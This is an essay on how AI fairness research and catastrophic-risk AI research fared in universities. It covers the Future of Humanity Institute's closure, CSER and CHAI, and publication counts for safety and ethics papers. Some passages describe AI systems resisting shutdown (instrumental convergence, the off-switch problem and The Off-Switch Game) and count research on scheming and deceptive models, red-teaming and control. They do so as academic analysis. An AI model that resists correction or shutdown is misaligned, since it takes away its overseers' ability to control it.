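Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, complain that computer scientists took one part of disparate impact law and called it disparate impact. In court, the parties must first settle or dispute the right comparison. If women say that the fire service in Brooklyn has hired too few of them, for example, its firefighters could be compared with the people of Brooklyn or with those of all New York City. The court then usually wants a test of statistical significance, which it gives more weight than the four-fifths ratio. Next, it considers the employer's justification and whether there is a less discriminatory alternative. A ratio below 0.8 is therefore neither necessary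 nor sufficient for the worker to win.

Courts have good reason to prefer other tests, because the ratio ignores sample size. If a company hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is again 0.67, but one different decision would have removed the gap. If it hires 60% of 5,000 men and 50% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the company passes, even though so large a difference would almost never arise by chance. Watkins and colleagues also point out that counting rejections instead of hires changes the result. Selection rates of 98% and 90% pass comfortably, but members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

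They found the ratio built into popular fairness software under the name "disparate impact". *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls the four-fifths rule the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. Lawyers had supplied the problem but did not control how software developers and researchers later treated it.

Some later work is closer to what lawyers do. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, wrote a paper with an economist and a computer scientist on how to search for less discriminatory alternatives in lending. Such a search belongs to the last stage of a disparate impact case. ACM FAccT accepted the paper for 2024, along with a version of the four-fifths critique.

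Federal support for disparate-impact law has weakened since then. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department then repealed its regulations on the subject without inviting public comment, according to *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group that opposes the change. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an executive order cannot abolish a worker's right to sue under it. The dispute also does little to stop law professors from building careers on the doctrine.

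### Posts, centres and students

*ACM FAccT 2025* (Hindi, 2025) lists seven papers at that year's conference from the University of Michigan School of Information, whose members also took part in a tutorial and a workshop-style session. Nazanin Andalibi co-wrote five of the papers, four of them about software said to detect people's emotions, including in job interviews. Another paper examined companies that sell public libraries automated audits of how diverse their collections are, a subject well suited to a school that used to be a library school.

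The UT Austin School of Information appointed David Gray Widder as an assistant professor in December 2025. Widder studies who has responsibility and power when many companies contribute parts to one AI system. Widder co-wrote a paper for FAccT the following June and helped to lead two sessions there. Woohyeuk Lee, a first-year doctoral student, was lead author of a paper with three of the school's professors, two of whom supervise him. The school therefore has permanent posts in the area, and its professors are training future candidates for such posts within an existing doctoral programme.

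Universities also set up centres. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) lists three from 2017 alone: the AI Now Institute at New York University, the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, and a joint initiative by MIT and Harvard. It also describes a dramatic increase in ethics teaching in computing and information degrees, which matters more for permanent posts than the centres do.

These examples show that the schools hire fairness researchers, but not how many. One can't count them from FAccT's lists of accepted papers, because many authors give only their university. Gillis, for instance, appears under "Columbia University", with no mention of the law school.

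### Did computer science departments take in more of them?

Most people who published fairness and ethics research probably worked in computer science, including artificial intelligence. The organisers of FAT* described their 2020 programme as "centered on computer science", despite its new tracks for other disciplines. Acuna and Liang, in *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*, estimated the main fields of people who published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to 2020. They assigned 46% to computer science, 24% to artificial intelligence, and about 1% each to sociology and psychology.

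However, these figures classify authors by what they published, not by where they worked. Acuna and Liang assigned each author the field in which they had published most often over ten years. A computer scientist who moved to Michigan's information school would still count as a computer scientist, and nearly a third of information school professors have doctorates in computing. Some authors also worked for companies, and Google was the largest single contributor to the two conferences, with 5%. The 70% is therefore probably well above the share of authors who worked in computer science departments.

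The information schools' size also limited how many fairness researchers they could employ. The 27 US schools had 708 professors between them, or about 26 each, and most studied something else. Relative to their size, the schools were probably unusually welcoming to fairness research, even if they employed only a modest minority of the growing field.

The work divides along similar lines. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* found that legal authors were much more likely than computer scientists to focus on a particular area, such as credit or policing, and on a particular group of people. Computer scientists covered a wider range of technologies, while legal authors mostly discussed classification or AI in general. A new method for reducing bias in image software fits much more naturally in a computer science department than in a law school. Self-reported expertise was unreliable, since many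 computer scientists listed law when their papers dealt with no particular legislation.

Some people who work on both computer science and law wanted their own venue. *SoK* (2025), a paper about the Symposium on Computer Science and Law, says that some papers at FAccT and similar conferences raise legal questions, but that only the symposium is devoted entirely to the overlap between the two disciplines.

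Computer scientists may also be taking over more of the subject. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) examined about 100,000 AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, using a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social problems. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0% of these sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. These teams were still much more likely to make a social question the main point of a paper.

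Markus and colleagues counted work on healthcare, misinformation and safety together with work on fairness, so the trend in fairness research alone could be different. They also sampled from arXiv because they wanted to study technical researchers. Most law professors publish elsewhere, so an article in the *California Law Review* would not have been in the sample.

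## Why did catastrophic-risk research not settle in an existing department?

Fairness researchers could teach courses in information schools and law schools. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the best-known university centre for catastrophic-risk research, required no teaching, as its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had wanted. He set it up in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. At its peak it had about 40 staff, and in 2018 it received what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024.

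The closure may mean that universities will not keep this kind of research, or only that one institute fell out with one faculty. Centres at Cambridge and Berkeley worked on similar subjects with different hosts, so they help distinguish between these explanations.

### A three-year project in a philosophy faculty

FHI belonged to philosophy largely because Bostrom already worked there. He had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, and learned from another young philosopher that James Martin, a rich IT entrepreneur, wanted to pay for research on the future. In 2005 Martin gave the university over £70 million, its largest gift at the time. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a small part of this was enough to employ a few people for three years.

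Anders Sandberg, who joined the Future of Humanity Institute in January 2006, was surprised that it ever started. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), he writes that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline, and that the institute began with none of these.

At first, the Future of Humanity Institute's researchers had to behave fairly conventionally. There were only three besides Bostrom, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, for a project the European Union funded. Outside academics sat on the institute's appointment panels and expected publications they could understand. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the group produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg thinks they wrote some of this just to pay the bills. Bostrom complained that a lack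 of unrestricted money forced them to chase academic grants and do less relevant work.

AI became a main subject somewhat later. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which threaten humanity with extinction or the permanent loss of its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers by 2012, so a university was employing people to work on catastrophic AI risk about two years before the first FAT/ML workshop on fairness.

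The book brought in money. In its first eleven years, up to 2016, FHI had raised a little over £4 million, about 60% of it from Martin's school at Oxford and the rest from a reinsurance company and private donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

FHI never spent a large part of the grant because the faculty had few administrators to handle appointments and later stopped making them. Frickel and Gross count jobs as well as money among the resources a movement needs. The distinction mattered here because the donor could fund salaries, but only the university could appoint people.

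Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from the ordinary demands of academic life. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual places. From 2018 the institute also funded doctoral students, but they took degrees in subjects such as law, engineering, computer science and zoology, so other departments trained and examined them. This arrangement was good for thinking about neglected questions, but it also meant that the philosophy faculty did not need the institute to teach its courses.

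### How the institute closed

In late 2020, staff at the Future of Humanity Institute learned that they could no longer hire or raise funds without negotiating an exception each time. The institute's AI governance team, by then its largest, left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the institute's closure statement. The public row over an old racist email of Bostrom's cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier.

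FHI's employment policy made the institute easy to close. Sandberg explains that dismissing people at Oxford is practically impossible, so the institute gave everyone contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. This let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates, but it also let the faculty close the institute without dismissing anyone, by waiting for the contracts to run out.

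FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. One administrator calculated that it had taken 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and FHI adopted "the Oxford" as a unit of administrative effort. During the first wave of Covid-19, a team under Jan Kulveit produced forecasts of the epidemic, and a donor offered to pay for a worldwide version. The team wanted to use the money to hire outside software engineers, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

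Some insiders put much of the blame on FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of its offences were small, as when someone forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a visitor and the faculty was left paying the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and reckoned it had set the institute back about a year.

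Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy did ask Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but staff told Ough that this was badly received.

We have much less evidence from Oxford's side. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short statement about regularly reviewing its research structures. Bostrom reports being told that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage the institute. His staff believed the freeze was meant to throttle them, but they were inferring other people's motives. The magazine that published Ough's article also receives money from FHI's largest donor. The insiders had less to gain from criticizing FHI than from criticizing Oxford, so I trust their criticisms of FHI more.

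Even a more tactful director would have had a difficult job, because FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty's administrators had to process contracts, grants and visitors for dozens of people whose work faculty members often could not judge. FHI's senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans worked.

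### Papers and ideas

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought that the faculty judged success by peer-reviewed, highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI judged it by "cool ideas that could improve the world".

Sandberg says, for example, that FHI's pandemic forecasts reached 10,000 users a day and that the team advised officials from several governments. By FHI's standards this was a triumph. A philosophy appointments committee would have had trouble giving the forecasters any credit, because the forecasts contained no philosophy. It would have given more credit for a careful article on Aristotle that two hundred people read. Neither standard is absurd. The faculty existed to produce and teach philosophy, and its members could judge the quality of philosophy much more reliably than they could judge which ideas would improve the world.

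Bostrom also complained that the faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired forty years later, look for another person to teach it. FHI wanted to be able to change subjects. Sandberg describes its usual method as finding a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, attracting people to it and then moving on.

But that practice gives ancient philosophy its lasting home at Oxford. An institute that plans to drop each topic once it is established can start several fields, as FHI did, and leave none of them with a permanent post.

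FHI's work was closer to what its faculty valued when the institute had little money. Its early researchers published dozens of journal papers because their grants and appointment panels required them. As donors gave larger sums with fewer conditions, the institute could follow its own judgement, and Ough thinks the mismatch with the faculty grew. Generous funding may therefore have made a university home less likely in this case, by removing a reason to do the work the faculty valued.

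The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. It also studied large questions about how to do the most good, but Ough describes it as less zany and "more academically legible". Oxford's philosophers were evidently willing to house work on the long-term future for some time if it came in a form they recognised.

### Two centres with different hosts

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. They announced it in November 2012, before they had an office or long-term funding. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, written nine months later, reports that a Cambridge research centre for the humanities and social sciences agreed to host it, Tallinn paid the initial costs, and FHI lent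 part of an administrator's time.

Rees and Price were the kind of senior scholars whom Frickel and Gross expect to start successful movements. With Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta, they also sought conventional funding, asking the European Research Council to pay for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". CSER later reported that the reviewers had ranked the bid highly but turned it down in the last round, and that two more private donors had stepped in. FHI later won €2 million from the same council for research on decision-making under deep uncertainty. Academic reviewers were therefore not all hostile to the subject, but the first rejection left CSER dependent on donors.

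Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) depended on more funders than Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did. In 2019 CSER secured a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, and matched it with private gifts. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked ten donors by name and said the centre had changed from a "start-up" into an established part of the university.

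CSER also found a more suitable host. In November 2023 it became one of the three founding centres of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity (CSER, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023). Another founding centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, does a lot of work on AI ethics, so the two fields compared here now share an institute. The institute is part of the university's School of Arts and Humanities, alongside the faculties of classics, philosophy and music, so CSER no longer needs one discipline to accept all its work.

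CSER's survival is limited evidence of how research on AI catastrophe fares in universities, because the centre studies many dangers. Matt Connelly, its director at the time, used the new institute's launch to describe a forthcoming book on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements, and did not list AI among its subjects. A university may find it easier to keep a centre that can also advise on volcanoes and food supplies.

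Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had a narrower subject and a much simpler position within its university. Stuart Russell, already a tenured professor of computer science and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded it in 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. He knew the Oxford group and had given the keynote at a 2013 conference on the philosophy of AI that FHI hosted. Neither his salary nor those of the other Berkeley professors who joined depended on the centre, so they would have stayed even if donors had lost interest and the centre had shrunk. Its students could take an ordinary doctorate in computer science and apply for the usual jobs in the field.

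| | FHI, Oxford | CSER, Cambridge | CHAI, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Bostrom throughout | Senior founders, then several directors | Russell, a computer scientist |
| Who housed the posts | Faculty of Philosophy | A humanities research centre, later an interdisciplinary institute | The professors' own departments, mainly computer science |
| Early funders | James Martin's school | Tallinn and other private donors | Open Philanthropy |
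| Later funders | Open Philanthropy, with some research grants | Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts | Open Philanthropy and other donors |
| Teaching | None required | A new master's course | Ordinary computer science teaching |

The table helps separate Oxford's quarrel with FHI from the wider problem. The forgotten SIM card, the leaked letter and the freeze were particular to FHI and probably explain why it closed in 2024. They can't explain why CSER, which had no comparable public breakdown, depended on one grant after another for its first decade. CSER struggled because no department needed a specialist in extinction, and FHI would have had the same problem even with a better manager. Berkeley avoided it because its professors already held posts in an established discipline. But a department hires such a professor as a computer scientist, and if that professor leaves, it may well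 choose a replacement who works on robotics.

### What would each department have had to accept?

A philosophy department needs arguments that other philosophers can referee, and catastrophic-risk research has some. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes the debate over "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because both would help with almost any goal. Ben Garfinkel objects that a property can be common among possible designs but rare among the designs people choose. For example, most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane. A philosopher can assess both arguments without knowing much about programming.

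The same philosopher could not have assessed much of FHI's work. The department would have had to give credit for epidemic forecasts, a technical plan for copying a brain onto a computer and advice to governments, and to appoint the people who did such work. Sandberg recalls that senior appointments from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange".

Computer scientists mostly want theorems, algorithms or experiments, and early work on catastrophic risk contained few of these. Burden and colleagues divide the history into a speculative period before 2000, a more mathematical one in the following decade or so, and an increasingly experimental one after 2014. Rees, who later helped found CSER, wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that some prophets of runaway machine intelligence were on the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, and a hiring committee could reasonably have agreed.

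By the middle of the 2010s, researchers had turned some of these worries into problems a computer scientist could work on. Suppose an AI system tries to score as many points as possible, and its designers want it to accept being switched off. They must decide how many points it gets when somebody presses the off button. If they award too few, the system has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If they award too many, the system has a reason to behave so badly that people will press it. If they make the system exactly indifferent to being switched off, it may take enormous gambles, because it loses nothing by being switched off when a gamble fails. Burden and colleagues credit this analysis to Nate Soares and co-authors.

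A group at CHAI proposed one answer in 2017, in a paper called "The Off-Switch Game". The authors made the system unsure what the person wants. Say it thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows what is good for them and will stop only the harmful action, the expected values are

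acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switching off: 0

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

"The Off-Switch Game" shows that an AI system does best by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, provided the person judges well and the system is uncertain about what they want. Despite these limits, a committee can check the proof, question the assumptions and compare the paper with others in the field. The paper's lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, later joined the computer science faculty at MIT.

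FHI's researchers also started publishing at AI conferences, partly because people in the field doubted that AI safety contained any real science. Computer science departments did not have to relax their standards much to hire such researchers, because the research had changed to meet those standards. Researchers whose work had not changed, such as those estimating how likely extinction is, had a much weaker case for a computer science post.

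Law and policy schools had less evidence by which to judge this research. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started FHI's governance team in 2017, and it produced work that a policy school could have recognised as policy research, including a study of the failed plan to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. The team also proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. A law school would have had to give credit for designing company rules for a situation that had not arisen, with hardly any cases or statutes to interpret. The team left Oxford after four years, so it never really tested whether a law or policy school would house it.

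Each of these departments could have hired someone to do part of the work, but none of them covered all of it, which is largely why the institutes existed.

### Posts in 2025 and 2026

CSER's recent job adverts show how far an institute can get towards a permanent home. In September 2024, during the last year of CSER's five-year funding, Cambridge advertised two assistant professorships there. According to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024), the successful candidates would run a new one-year master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, and do most of the teaching. Cambridge described it as the first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The new staff would also publish in suitable journals and raise outside funding, and some might report to another faculty as well, depending on their discipline.

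These are quite ordinary academic duties, almost the reverse of those at FHI. But the contracts lasted four years, and AI was only one of about a dozen possible specialisms. Charlotte Hammer, who now has the title of Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience, works on health security, as CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* notes.

In spring 2025 CSER advertised for a teaching associate to help with the course, which was due to take its first students that October (CSER 2025). S. M. Amadae had become director in March. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, Amadae is a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, and has a tenured post at the University of Helsinki.

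By December 2025 the university was calling the master's course "popular" and looking for another assistant professor to teach on it. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) offered £47,389 to £59,966 a year, with funds for three years "in the first instance". It invited experts on natural disasters, international security and "future technological developments with transformative potential", which would include AI. In April 2026 CSER was seeking a researcher for a project to help civil servants use university research. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, was paying for the project, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026).

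None of these five posts was permanent or reserved for research on AI catastrophe. They still show progress since 2012, when CSER had no students or office. There is now public money and teaching as well as private gifts. A master's course can prepare students for a doctorate, but it does not replace one.

Oxford still employs some of FHI's former researchers. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a popular book on existential risk while at FHI, now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, founded with a gift from James Martin. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new centre outside Oxford.

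## What do publication records show about the two fields?

Researchers who turned worries about AI into papers with theorems and experiments could get jobs in ordinary computer science departments. Publication records show how common such papers have become. The records are a less reliable guide to catastrophic-risk research, because anyone counting thousands of papers has to rely mostly on titles and abstracts, where authors who worry about extinction often have no reason to mention it.

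### Safety papers at machine learning conferences

Safety papers have multiplied quickly, according to a count from November 2026. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected 69,290 papers accepted to the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and the other three (FAccT, AIES and the much smaller EAAMO) cover ethics and society. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, and then to remove those that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing.

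In 2020 the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers, 0.5% of the total. In 2025 they accepted 1,282, or 6.4%, and safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213. Most of the growth came after 2023, when there were still only 160 safety papers. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the seven machine learning and language conferences, and the other 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences.

A doctoral student in technical AI safety can therefore publish at the conferences that computer science hiring committees know best. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores, while about 1% studied people. So a reviewer who normally judges new training methods needs few new skills to judge most safety papers.

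About two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the same conferences, and the share at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. So FAccT gave fairness researchers another place to publish without confining them to it. However, almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference, were about privacy, so the totals overstate how much fairness and accountability work these conferences publish.

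### How much of this work is about catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and put general work on reliability in a separate class. Even so, 72% of their 2,182 safety papers were on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about the dangers that feature most in public warnings. Fourteen dealt with models that scheme or deceive, eleven with tests for dangerous capabilities, two with controlling a model that might be working against its users, and one with biological risks.

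That figure probably undercounts research motivated by catastrophe, because each paper was allowed only one main topic and some of the other topics also grew out of fears about very capable AI. Scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems whose work is too difficult or extensive to check, accounted for 113 papers. Another 37 were on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Adding both brings the total to 178 papers, still only about 8%. Some interpretability researchers also hope to catch a deceptive AI one day, but their abstracts could look much the same as those of colleagues who only want to know why a model makes mistakes.

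Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers stayed about the same, at roughly six in the first year and eight in the last. Its share fell because the rest of safety research grew enormously, mostly through work on attacking language models and restricting what they will do.

This pattern fits the expectation drawn earlier from Frickel and Gross that the parts of catastrophic-risk research people can describe as reliability engineering would enter universities first. But companies were also selling chatbots by then, and they needed the chatbots to refuse requests for help making a bomb, regardless of anyone's views on extinction risk. This commercial explanation fits the pattern equally well, and the publication counts can't distinguish between the two.

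Silva and Oduro focused mainly on race. They argue that AI safety cannot protect everyone while it neglects anti-Black racism, and they found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that these counts are low partly because their rules for sorting papers place most work on social bias under ethics. They also found that about 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, a result that depends less on those rules.

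Their labels are less reliable for small categories than for large ones, because a few errors could easily change a total of 28 but would hardly affect a total of 2,182. When a different language model repeated the sorting on a sample, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics at all in 98% of cases. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper in only 85% of cases, and much of that agreement could be due to chance.

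### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because safety and ethics papers can appear at the same conference without their authors working together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the venues cover machine learning or language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

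The researchers drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and asked a language model to remove papers that used the terms but were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that used only safety terms counted as safety, those that used only ethics terms counted as ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. The two fields had almost the same number of papers, with 2,874 on safety and 2,959 on ethics. Another 609 were mixed.

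The tie depends heavily on the lists of search terms. The safety terms include "existential risk" and "shutdown problem", but also "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a paper that explains loan decisions to rejected applicants could easily count as safety. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, Roytburg and Miller found that the terms caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model then removed nearly half of the papers the terms had selected, which must have filtered out many irrelevant ones. It did less to correct papers assigned to the wrong field, because the terms still determined each paper's field.

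Silva and Oduro applied their own definitions to the papers that appeared in both collections. They agreed with 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. They classed most of the other "safety" papers as work on reliability or as ordinary machine learning. Some used "safe" to describe a program that learns cautiously. Neither definition is simply wrong, but the broader one includes a lot of engineering unrelated to catastrophe.

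The main result in Roytburg and Miller's paper concerns homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two authors in the same group. In a hypothetical example, safety researchers Ana, Ben and Chen have all written papers with each other, which makes three links. Among ethics researchers, Dara has written with Eli, and Eli with Fay, which makes two more. Chen and Dara have also written a paper together. Five of the six links join authors in the same group, so overall homophily is 5/6, or 83%.

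Of the safety researchers' four links, three (75%) are with each other. Of the ethics researchers' three links, two (67%) are with each other. Both percentages are below the overall figure because the link between Chen and Dara counts against each group but appears only once in the total.

The real figures are very similar: 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. For every link between the groups, there were about 2.8 links among safety authors and 2.1 among ethics authors, and

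(2.8 + 2.1) ÷ (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%.

If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, about 51% of the links would have stayed within a group, so random pairing doesn't explain the separation, which is quite large.

But the sum works only if links involving mixed authors are left out. The same is true of Roytburg and Miller's figures for papers, so they probably left these links out. This matters because 51% of the 4,564 authors they studied, all of whom had at least two papers in the collection, were mixed. Suppose a seventh researcher, Gus, has used both sets of terms and written papers with Ana and Eli. Gus connects the two groups directly, yet the figure stays at 83%. If Gus's two links counted as outside a group, it would fall to five in eight, or 63%.

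People who stick to one field therefore mostly write with others in the same field. This does not mean that four fifths of all collaboration in safety and ethics takes place inside closed groups. However, some authors may be labelled as mixed because of a single incidental word in an abstract, so half is probably too high an estimate of how many actually work on both.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results, however, are about authors rather than papers. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, such as Ana to Chen to Dara. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors appeared in 88.1% of these chains. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the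 concentration comes from some researchers having far more co-authors than others.

The chains also suggest a milder division than the homophily figure does. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so, which means that, by this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers, on average, than to each other.

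### Do the papers discuss the other field?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how researchers in each field wrote about the other. They collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score nearly all of them from 1 to 4 on how seriously each paper discussed the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined ideas from both. They classified papers that scored below 3 on both scales as "disengagement", and these made up 95.4% of the total.

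A paper could mention the other field and still count as disengaged. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field somewhere, but usually in passing. Disengagement is not necessarily a fault, since someone writing about the four-fifths rule has little reason to discuss whether a future AI would resist being switched off. Comparing the two fields with another neighbouring pair, such as privacy and computer security, would help show whether 95% is unusual.

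The other 163 papers are more informative about relations between the fields. Only 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the other field's whole way of framing the problem, but that was over four times the rate among safety papers. Safety papers were more likely to combine the two fields' ideas or put them side by side. Papers that engaged closely with the other field, whether to build on its ideas or reject them, often dealt with whose values an AI system should follow. None of them proposed ways to make models more robust against attack, which was the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

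These scores involve a good deal of judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately on one question and less on the other. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher agreement is not a fully independent check.

How they collected the papers is better evidence about university homes than the 95.4%. For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT (942 papers) and AIES (833). For safety, they had no such conference, so they started with the papers from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, and added work by the laboratories and individuals mentioned earlier. They included preprints, papers posted online before or without peer review, because safety researchers often publish that way. The safety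 total was 1,780 papers.

A sociologist on a hiring committee can browse FAccT's programme to see what good fairness research looks like. To learn the same about safety research, they would have to know which laboratories to look up, or be able to pick out the safety papers among thousands at NeurIPS.

The method also makes the fields look more separate than they are. The ethics sample leaves out the general machine learning conferences, where Silva and Oduro found about two thirds of ethics papers. Researchers who publish there may well know more about safety than the typical FAccT author. The safety sample favours well-known laboratories and people.

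| | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 2,182 | 2,874 | 1,780 |
| Ethics papers | 4,226 | 2,959 | 1,775 |
| Source of safety papers | Ten conferences | Twelve venues | An earlier review, 35 laboratories and individuals |
| Source of ethics papers | The same ten conferences | The same twelve venues | FAccT and AIES |
| How they told the fields apart | A language model with a narrow definition of safety | Lists of terms | Where each paper came from |
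| Preprints | Excluded | Excluded | Included for safety |

Leaving out preprints avoids counting a paper twice and excludes unrefereed work. It also excludes much of what catastrophic-risk researchers write, including forum posts and reports from non-profits. The counts miss some fairness research too, because none of the three collections includes law reviews. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, for example, would not have qualified for any of them even if it had appeared in the right years. The counts are therefore most complete for the technical work in both fields, which is also the work most like other computer science.

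Some social science doctoral students tried to avoid the problem by choosing 200 influential safety papers from 2015 to 2025, using reading lists, forums and landmark publications. They then mapped which institutions' researchers had written papers together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more of the 200 papers than any university did, but elite universities were the most central, meaning they had the most links to other well-connected institutions.

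University affiliations on safety papers don't prove that the field already has a university home. A doctoral student who writes a paper while on a donor-funded fellowship may well list a university affiliation, and so may the supervising professor. The MATS fellowship alone has contributed to about 185 papers, almost as many as the whole collection contains. The map also doesn't distinguish a tenured professor from a student about to leave for a company. Over 60% of the best-connected quarter of authors had more than one affiliation, and most authors with several affiliations had changed employers in mid-career.

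### Does technical AI safety have a venue of its own?

Technical AI safety has a place at the main machine learning conferences, but those conferences belong to a wider field. FAccT's organisers could give law its own track because they ran the conference. Safety researchers can't arrange for political scientists to review papers on AI treaties at NeurIPS. Relying on machine learning conferences suits researchers who design tests for chatbots much better than those who study how a catastrophe might unfold.

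Of Roytburg and Miller's twelve venues, SaTML was the closest to a specialist safety conference, but it supplied only 112 of their 6,442 papers. It focuses mainly on security and trustworthiness, so it only partly overlaps with technical AI safety.

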